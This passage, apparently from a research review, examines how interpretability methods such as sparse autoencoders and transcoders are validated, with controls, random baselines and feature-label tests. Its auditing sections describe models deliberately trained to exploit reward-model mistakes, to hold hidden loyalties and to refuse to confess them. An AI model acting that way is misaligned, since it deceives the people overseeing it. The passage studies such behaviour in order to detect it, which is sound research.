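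They tested these predictions on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, but some broad features disappeared and came back. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, whereas principal component analysis, an older technique, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15 per cent.

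These predictions could easily have failed, so their success is informative. However, both models tested were embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, and models that write text might behave differently. The persistence could also come from strong patterns in the texts, which any good summary of the activations would pick up whether or not the model's own computation uses them as units.

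### Consistency as a standard, and why it is not enough

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report how consistent their features are as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If features change with the random seed, nobody can replicate a circuit built from them, and someone has to label every new dictionary from scratch. Outsiders who cannot inspect a company's private training data have even more reason to ask for consistency, because they have few other ways to check the company's features.

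Their proposed score pairs the features of two dictionaries in the best possible way and averages the similarities:

score = (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of features, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions in the i-th pair. Because the sign is ignored, two opposite directions count as a match. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

This can't be compared directly with the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose reported, because one figure is an average and the other is the share of pairs that pass a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary at a different place in the model, and for each design they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The studies disagree about TopK, which was among the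 most consistent designs in the later study and one of the less consistent in the earlier one. Part of the reason may be that the standard SAEs in the later study had many rarely active features, which lowered their average.

Common features were far more consistent than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest, which were active at most about twice per million tokens. This is a problem for anyone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour, because the relevant features may well be rare.

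A perfectly consistent feature can also be an artefact. If coloured shapes always have the same strength, a sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features with every seed, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Likewise, retraining the transcoder in Olah's small example would probably produce the memorising feature again, because the repeated input that produced it is in the data on every run.

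Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that finding a feature repeatedly doesn't by itself validate its supposed meaning. In an artificial test they describe, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of 128 known features when it kept 20 active, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. Researchers choose how many to keep active and normally use the same number for every seed, so they can't detect a wrong choice by comparing runs.

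Low consistency doesn't prove that features are false either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with twice as many features as their artificial data required. The dictionaries from different runs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other with only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true one, and different runs learned different selections.

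### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Comparing two learned dictionaries doesn't test either one against anything known to belong to the network. Neurons are known to belong to it because its designers built them in, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the neurons of the layer that the transcoder imitates.

In the models they studied, each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation for an input x is

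a = σ(g·x) · (u·x)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds to roughly one input direction, which is u + g if a is positive and u − g if a is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski count these as two units, so a layer with 10,240 neurons has 20,480 units. They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron. Their usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, though they use 0.6 for some comparisons.

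Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but active much more often than other features. About two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9 per cent of one public transcoder's dictionary and 64 per cent of its activations at the 0.6 threshold. They were usually less common in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then ran three tests of whether the remaining features also correspond to something in the layer. The first compared Jacobians, which describe how outputs respond to small changes in the input. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of contributions from its active features, so they could calculate it for any group of features. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone aligned with the real layer's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, at about 0.3, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Five other public transcoders for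 Gemma models gave similar results in late layers. The remaining features helped to reproduce the layer's outputs but captured almost nothing of how the layer responds to small changes.

For the second test, they trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in seed and looked for features that appeared in both. The first three columns of figures below are in thousands of features, and the last two are calculated from them.

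| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 94% | 9% |
| 65k | 13.0 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 94% | 6% |
| 128k | 16.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 94% | 5% |
| 256k | 20.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 89% | 3% |
| 1M | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 91% | 1% |

Making the dictionary 32 times as large only about doubled the number of recurring features. The largest dictionary had 22,000 of them, close to the 20,480 units that the neurons already provide. But slightly more than half of those 22,000 were not neuron features, so the two totals are close partly by coincidence.

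The third test measured how far training had moved each feature from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the neuron features had a median similarity of about 0 to their starting directions, so training had turned them completely away from where they began. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48. Some had barely moved, and a feature that stays near its starting direction reflects the random seed at least as much as it reflects the network.

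In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder with directions close to those of neurons. After training, 92 per cent of the features still had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron on the encoder side, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. Reconstruction was no worse. Many different dictionaries could therefore meet the reconstruction and sparsity objectives, and the starting point strongly influenced which one training produced.

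### Evidence from the model's behaviour

If neurons already carry most of what matters, keeping only the most active ones should preserve the model's predictions. This helps explain why pruned neurons with a trained correction imitated Gemma 3 4B better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in the Qwen and Llama families. But without the correction, the pruned neurons imitated Gemma's predictions poorly, and the error in the layers' outputs was larger than if every output had been replaced with the average.

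Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced part of this ability to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy from about 94 to 23.6 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 features of a public transcoder that write to the same few dimensions as those neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

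In their summary, Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this drop to neuron features, but their detailed results complicate that explanation. Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched a neuron's output direction, and removing only these lowered accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. Yet removing both groups lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, which would be surprising if the 24 did nothing. Each group may partly make up for the loss of the other.

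### What the other features might be

The case against the other features is strongest for TopK transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own threshold for becoming active. With 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred across seeds but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these features are. In the JumpReLU transcoder whose starting directions they had saved, most of the active features had also moved far from those directions during training, whether or not they matched neurons.

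The Jacobian test covers only very small changes to the input. A feature that contributes little to the Jacobian might still correctly describe what happens when an activation changes substantially. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test this systematically.

Transcoders also detect some things that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the feature and the neuron that best signalled each pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that activated each one most strongly contained the right pair for 75.6 per cent of the features and almost none of the neurons. This shows that the transcoder's dictionary is useful for finding word pairs. It is weaker evidence that the layer treats a pair as a unit, because the transcoder receives the layer's input and could detect a pattern there that the layer doesn't use.

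Some real units may also consist of a few neurons acting together. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons respond more specifically to "red". If such combinations are common, a definition based on matching a single neuron will miss real units.

### How independent are the three tests?

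The tests based on Jacobians, seeds and starting directions all favour neuron features, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Perrin's routes to Avogadro's number. Perrin's routes could go wrong in unrelated ways, while these tests overlap. Two random starting directions are almost perpendicular, so a feature that fails the third test by staying near its start will usually differ between seeds and fail the second test too.

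Neuron features also succeed on the first test partly because of how they are defined. A layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature selected because its weights match a neuron's is likely to match part of this sum whenever the neuron is active. The poor result for the other features is more informative, because a mixture of several neurons could also have matched the sum.

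Perrin's value also stayed nearly the same when he changed the grains, liquid and temperature. Here, replacing TopK with JumpReLU changed the results of two of the tests for features that don't match neurons. The tests still provide good evidence that neuron features reflect real parts of the layer, but don't justify dismissing the rest of the dictionary.

The addition study comes closer to using separate methods. Feucht and colleagues identified their 28 neurons without a transcoder, and the transcoder's developers had not trained it to find them. Yet many of its addition features matched those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the features by the dimensions that the neurons write to, which made some resemblance likely. But features that write to those dimensions could also have matched many different mixtures of the neurons, so a close match to individual neurons was not guaranteed.

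## What happens when the methods are tried where the answer is known?

Retraining an SAE shows whether its features recur, but not how often the method reports a feature that the network lacks or misses one that is there. To measure those rates, researchers have to apply the method to a case where they already know the answer.

A negative control is a case with nothing to find. Robert Wood created one when he removed the prism that supposedly spread N-rays into a spectrum. A positive control is a case where somebody has planted the answer, like the tiny metal grids that Hacking used to argue that microscopes can be trusted. Negative controls measure how often a method finds something that isn't there. As with tests of labels, a method's positive results mean little until somebody has measured that rate. Positive controls measure how often it misses something that is there. If a method finds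 only 10 of 100 planted features, its failure to find a feature in a real network is very weak evidence that it's absent.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to track the emotional scenes (recounted in Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*).

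A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, about ten will pass. A stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests removes most of these false positives. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that Bennett's team made this adjustment and no clusters of voxels passed. They reported this only in the text, while their famous picture showed the unadjusted result. The study's message was only that researchers should adjust for the number of tests, though many people have since cited it as evidence that brain scans can't be trusted.

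Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They replaced its weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted this better than chance.

Their remedy is to treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate, which researchers calculate from limited data and should test against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that a random network would give the same result. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomized copies, and calculates

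p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every copy to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but none passed this test. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Even those results are provisional because, as with the salmon, the threshold wasn't adjusted for the number of tests. This version of BERT has 12 layers, and adjusting for 12 separate tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which requires at least about 240 copies. That adjustment is probably too strict, since neighbouring layers resemble each other, but some adjustment is necessary.

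Méloux and colleagues consider this test a very low bar. It can show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but two incompatible explanations might both pass. For example, the dictionaries of languages and topics could both fit a trained network better than a random network. Méloux and colleagues call an interpretability task identifiable if only one of the permitted explanations gives the smallest error on the questions the researcher wants to answer. They think most current tasks are not identifiable, and that a comparison with random networks can't make them identifiable.

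### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at various depths. Besides the ordinary trained models, they used four altered versions:

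- One had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the model.
- Another was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the start and end of the network.
- A third had the weights that the model started with before any training.
- The fourth kept its trained weights but received a new random list of numbers every time a token occurred, so the same word never looked the same twice.

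Heap and colleagues expected scores no better than chance on the fourth version, which was the control. A language model described 100 features from each SAE based on examples, then used each description to judge which marked tokens had really activated the feature.

In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained version and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures followed the same broad pattern. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size.

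Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The two findings are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of the smallest models scored lower than trained ones, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. The scores therefore separated trained models from random ones least well at the largest sizes tested, and researchers mostly want to explain large models.

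### What a random network still contains

One reply is that a random network isn't really a dead salmon. It processes real text, and random weights don't remove the structure of the text. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, with strengths z and directions D. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same and only the directions have changed, so an SAE that recovers z from the output is correct. Heap and colleagues discuss this possibility, and also the possibility that random networks create sparse structure of their own. They found some support for both in small experiments. For example, pure noise became easier to describe with few features after it passed through a random two-layer network.

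The features Heap and colleagues list fit this account. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A feature of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. To compare the models more systematically, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, but in random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

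Whether a random network is a negative control therefore depends on the claim. A random network has plenty of sparse structure, so the right control for a claim about sparse structure is the version in which words have no consistent form, and the scores did distinguish that version. For a claim that a feature reflects something the model learned, the random network is the right control, but the scores often failed to distinguish it. Readers will take "the deception feature was active" as a claim about what the model learned.

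The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be rare in the data, so the data would contain less structure for a random network to preserve.

### Dictionaries with random parts

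Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. If standard scores reflect what an SAE has learned, they should fall sharply when it can't learn. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
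- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move a little. Whenever a direction's cosine similarity to its starting point drops below 0.8, training pulls it back.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change, so the patterns that activate each feature are set in advance. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the feature directions.

Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of text. They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction.

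For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE, and a second copy used each description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. For probing, the score was the accuracy of the one feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as favourable reviews, from other texts. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests. The causal editing test put feature values from one word, such as "Tokyo", into the activation for another, such as "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

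The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The baseline scored 0.69 on probing to the SAE's 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing to the SAE's 0.72. The detailed results below are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
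|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline figures compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

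Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two models, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small, which is still a problem for the tests. Someone who reads that a new SAE scored 0.72 on probing would probably not guess that one with random directions scores 0.69.

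The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. This may explain why, in one layer of Llama 3 8B, a baseline scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. The trained SAE, at 0.527, barely edited anything in that layer either, so we can conclude little from its similarity to the baselines. The scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in Gemma's middle layer are well above 0.5, so the comparison there is much more informative.

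### How random were the baselines?

Both decoder baselines can still learn, because their encoders train freely. The interpretability and probing tests depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so good scores on them don't show that learning is unnecessary. The frozen encoder is a fairer test, and it did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

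The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than a limit of 0.8 might suggest. Suppose a feature's starting direction s is perpendicular to some true feature f. Training may move it to

0.8s + 0.6f

which still has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point but now has a similarity of 0.6 to the true feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like this layer of Gemma, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a given true direction lies within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out a close match to the true feature, but not a substantial partial one.

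They also tried a limit of 0.95. By the same reasoning, this allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 to a true feature perpendicular to the start. The share of variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but editing scores fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64. If these tests measured how closely features match true directions, we would expect a much larger drop.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because of what they saw while training an ordinary SAE. After 5 per cent of training, it explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise found that many transcoder features stayed near their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current tests, not SAEs themselves, and recommend training the three baselines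 alongside any new design. They did not test transcoders, so their figures may not apply to replacement models.

### Planting the features

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. Nobody knows either number for a real network.

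When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), though they explained about two thirds of the variance.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of examples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The absence of a feature for some rare and dangerous behaviour from an SAE is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

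This test was hard because 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions. When a feature contributes about 1 to a reading along its direction, the others typically add interference of about √(20/100), or 0.45. Heap and colleagues ran a positive control with 512 features in 256 dimensions, but only about five were active at a time, so the same calculation gives interference of at most 0.14. With suitable settings, their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. The difficulty of the harder test can't fully explain why three designs failed it, though, because TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, so the activations must have contained enough information to recover them.

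Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, in the way that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. No design they tried recovered the features perfectly. One that picks its active features one at a time reconstructed the activations better than the others but did not learn the true features, because it used its extra flexibility to fit the interference between features.

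The two research groups disagree about which design works best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features more closely than the other designs they tried. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same artificial data, with different settings and a different score for recovery, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. So even when researchers know every true feature, they still have to choose how to measure whether a design has found them.

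Researchers can also use artificial data to check directly whether a test score measures what they use it to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and checks whether probing and two other standard scores rise when an SAE recovers more of the true features.

### Networks with a known program or grammar

Artificial activations contain features but no computation, so they can't show whether a method finds the right mechanism. Researchers have therefore also built networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. Lange and colleagues built their small Boolean network by hand, while Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. But compiled weights look quite different from trained weights. InterpBench, from 2024, reduces this difference by training networks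 to follow a known circuit. The Tracr and InterpBench networks are small and perform simple tasks.

Another option is to train a network in the ordinary way on a language whose rules are known. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) did this with matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. The networks learned the rules almost perfectly, producing valid sequences more than 99 per cent of the time. TopK SAEs then found features that corresponded to the rules. One was active only on adjectives. Another, in the arithmetic network, was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence.

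If when the network stopped depended on the arithmetic feature, changing the feature should make the network stop too early or too late. Menon and colleagues set the feature to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value. In the examples they give, the network still wrote exactly as many expressions as the sequence needed. Changing the adjective feature had no visible effect either.

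The SAEs had passed one positive control, since they found information that a successful network must track. But the grammar doesn't specify where or how the network tracks it, so finding a feature that matches a rule is much weaker evidence than finding a step that was deliberately built into a compiled program.

### Looking for a hidden objective

All these networks are much simpler than the models people want to monitor. In an auditing game, researchers train an unusual behaviour or goal into a full-sized language model and ask others to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high ratings by exploiting known mistakes in the systems that rate its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights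 and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which lacked that access, did not.

This was a real success at finding a planted answer, but it is hard to say how much SAEs contributed. The teams also probed the model's behaviour and searched its training data, and a document describing the objective could reveal it without an SAE feature.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to compare tools. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. Each was also trained not to confess, in one of two ways. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made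 ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the target model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

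That result counts against one way of using SAEs more than against SAEs in general. The tool showed the investigator the most active features on 50 generic prompts, which might never have triggered a secret loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools whose output contained good evidence often failed to help, because the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate signal from noise or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. An auditing game therefore tests the tool and its user together. The setting can also matter a lot. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations beat other interpretability tools on models trained to keep secrets. In *AuditBench*, the same kind of tool was among the best of those that look inside the model, but it did worse than the best prompting tools.

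The scoring also gives little information about false alarms. The investigator always made ten guesses, so even a successful run could include nine wrong ones. An auditor of a real model would need to know which guess to believe, and whether the investigator would have produced an equally alarming list for a model with no hidden behaviour.

### When does success carry over?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their artificial data as a lower-bound test. The data satisfy the assumptions on which SAEs are built, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model. This reasoning is sound provided that the artificial task isn't harder than the real one in some other way, such as having more interference. Passing the test shows only that a design works when its assumptions are true, and researchers still want to know whether they are true of language models.

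TopK was easily the best of four designs at recovering the 3,200 planted features. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained it on activations from Gemma, versions with random parts scored nearly as well as the fully trained one, as they had for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified setup. That may be right, but the standard tests may instead be too crude to detect a real advantage.

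A method deserves more trust if it keeps working when researchers vary the planted cases in ways that might matter. The tools in *AuditBench* did not do this well. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, tools that look inside the model raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues report that tools that helped on the easier models often made results worse on the harder ones. The models had the same planted behaviours and differed only in their training. A tool that fails when the training changes may well fail on a behaviour that nobody planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

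A positive control is also more convincing if it predicts something about real networks that researchers can check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their artificial data reproduced several patterns already known from language models, including that the SAEs with the best reconstruction do not have the best features. This is some evidence that the data resemble real activations in relevant ways. The evidence would be stronger if researchers first saw a pattern in the artificial data and then confirmed it in a language model.

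Planted hidden objectives are probably easier to find than real ones. When a model has learned its behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, a tool may succeed by picking up traces of those descriptions. An objective that arose during ordinary training might not be described anywhere in the data. It might also depend on features that are active only a few times in a million tokens, and SAEs were most likely to miss such features when researchers planted them.

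## How can the name given to a feature be checked?

A feature found in an ordinary network has no name until somebody gives it one, and the name can be wrong even if the feature is real. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" reappears with every random seed and later layers depend on it. It might still respond to accusations rather than to deception. Better training or a larger dictionary would not correct the label.

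### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a feature by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the twenty or so passages where the feature is most active, and writing down what they have in common. If somebody tells a lie in all twenty, "deception" is a natural label, but "accusations", "crime stories" and "the word 'lie' and its synonyms" may fit the same passages equally well. Checking "deception" against those passages is circular, because the researchers chose the label to fit them.

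The list also leaves out most of what the feature does. It doesn't include lies that failed to activate the feature, or passages that activated it weakly. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their features had further meanings that appeared among the weak activations.

### Scoring a label automatically

A dictionary may have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to a language model, at first for single neurons in GPT-2, as Šekrst and Geld recount. Other researchers soon adapted the procedure to SAEs:

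1. Collect passages on which the feature is active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a label.
3. Give a language model only the label and have it predict the feature's activation at each word of some other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

For example, suppose the real activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 4 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 2, 8, 2 and 0. The correlation is about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

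Using other passages in step 3 removes the simplest kind of circularity, but Bills and colleagues warned that a label can still score well by describing something correlated with what the neuron does. If nearly every lie in the test passages occurs in a crime story, "deception" and "crime stories" will get similar scores, and the wrong label will fail only when it is tested on different data.

Many researchers, including Korznikov and colleagues, now use a simpler version of step 3, in which the model only has to judge which passages activate the feature. The result depends heavily on which passages the test includes. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected activating examples. Support is moderate if the label predicts activations on unseen passages, both those that activate the feature and those that don't. For stronger support, the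 label must also be accurate on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble examples of the labelled concept but aren't, and must distinguish the feature from similar features.

Several newer methods that they survey are designed to find such failures. Some use an AI agent to design the tests, some revise a label whenever they find a counterexample, and one checks whether the same description also fits unrelated features. Other methods describe what a feature makes the model more likely to write, which may differ from what activates the feature.

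### A "deception" feature on four kinds of text

Suppose feature 2,117 has the label "someone is trying to mislead the listener", and we test it on four kinds of text, with 100 examples of each. The numbers here are invented.

| Kind of text | Is anyone trying to mislead the listener? | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | Yes | 95 |
| Fiction | No | 70 |
| Sarcasm | No | 60 |
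| Formal prose | No | 5 |

Recall is the share of true cases on which the feature activates, which is 95 per cent here. Specificity is the share of other texts on which it does not activate. If formal prose were the only comparison, specificity would also be 95 per cent, and the label would look excellent. With fiction and sarcasm included, specificity is only 55 per cent, or 165 of 300 texts.

A random sample of comparison texts could easily miss this problem, because most ordinary text is more like the formal prose. But the problem would matter a great deal if the feature were used as a monitor for lies. In a set of 10,000 texts, of which 100 contain lies, 1,000 are fiction, 500 are sarcastic and 8,400 are formal prose, the monitor would raise 1,515 alarms, and only 95, about one in 16, would be for lies.

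A better label for the same feature would be "the text makes statements that aren't literally true". Lies, fiction and sarcasm all fit this label, and the feature activates on 225 of these 300 texts and on only 5 of the 100 others.

Even this label would be based only on texts that the model reads. To test whether the feature shows that the model itself is deceiving someone, researchers need cases where the model writes something that contradicts information it has.

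### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested feature labels on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model with 32 layers. They used a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. OpenAI's model o4-mini had labelled these features.

Some labels matched their features well. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It was more active on sentences about coffee than on sentences about cafés in general, and least active on unrelated sentences.

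A feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", turned out to respond to the token "coff", including in "coffin". A supposed "Morocco" feature responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and a feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded to a photographer's exposure settings. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

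The "coff" and "mor" cases are much more damaging to the labels than to the features. Texts about coffee often contain "coff" and texts about coffins are rare, so the most active examples would probably not have revealed the mistake in the label. Ronge and colleagues consider the cases a problem for SAEs themselves, since the aim was to find human concepts and not strings of letters. That seems too harsh, because language models read and write tokens. A feature for "coff" may be a real part of how the network works, and the label "the letters 'coff'" would describe it accurately.

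Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for cafés and "cold brew" for drinks, and measured how strongly each feature responded to each group of terms. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups, when about one would be expected by chance. The "drinks" feature mainly responded to words after "cup of" or "drank". It was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

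Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say they lacked the resources to test a representative sample, so the study doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. It does show that labels in a widely used collection can fail tests that take only a few sentences to write.

### Construct validity as a standard for labels

Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as anxiety, which no single measurement defines, but it is also a useful standard for feature labels. Two tests of it have become common. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring a trait agree, so people who score high on an anxiety questionnaire should also seem anxious to an interviewer. Discriminant validity means that the scores can be separated from measures of similar traits. If the questionnaire picks out depressed people just as well as anxious ones, "anxiety"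 is the wrong name for what it measures.

The first test, applied to labels, is whether methods with different weaknesses support the same name. If a feature is labeled "lies", for example, people could judge which texts contain lies, and a classifier trained on the original activations could predict this separately. If one language model writes a label and another copy of it scores the label, their agreement is weaker evidence, because both copies may associate "coffee" with the same passages and overlook "coffin".

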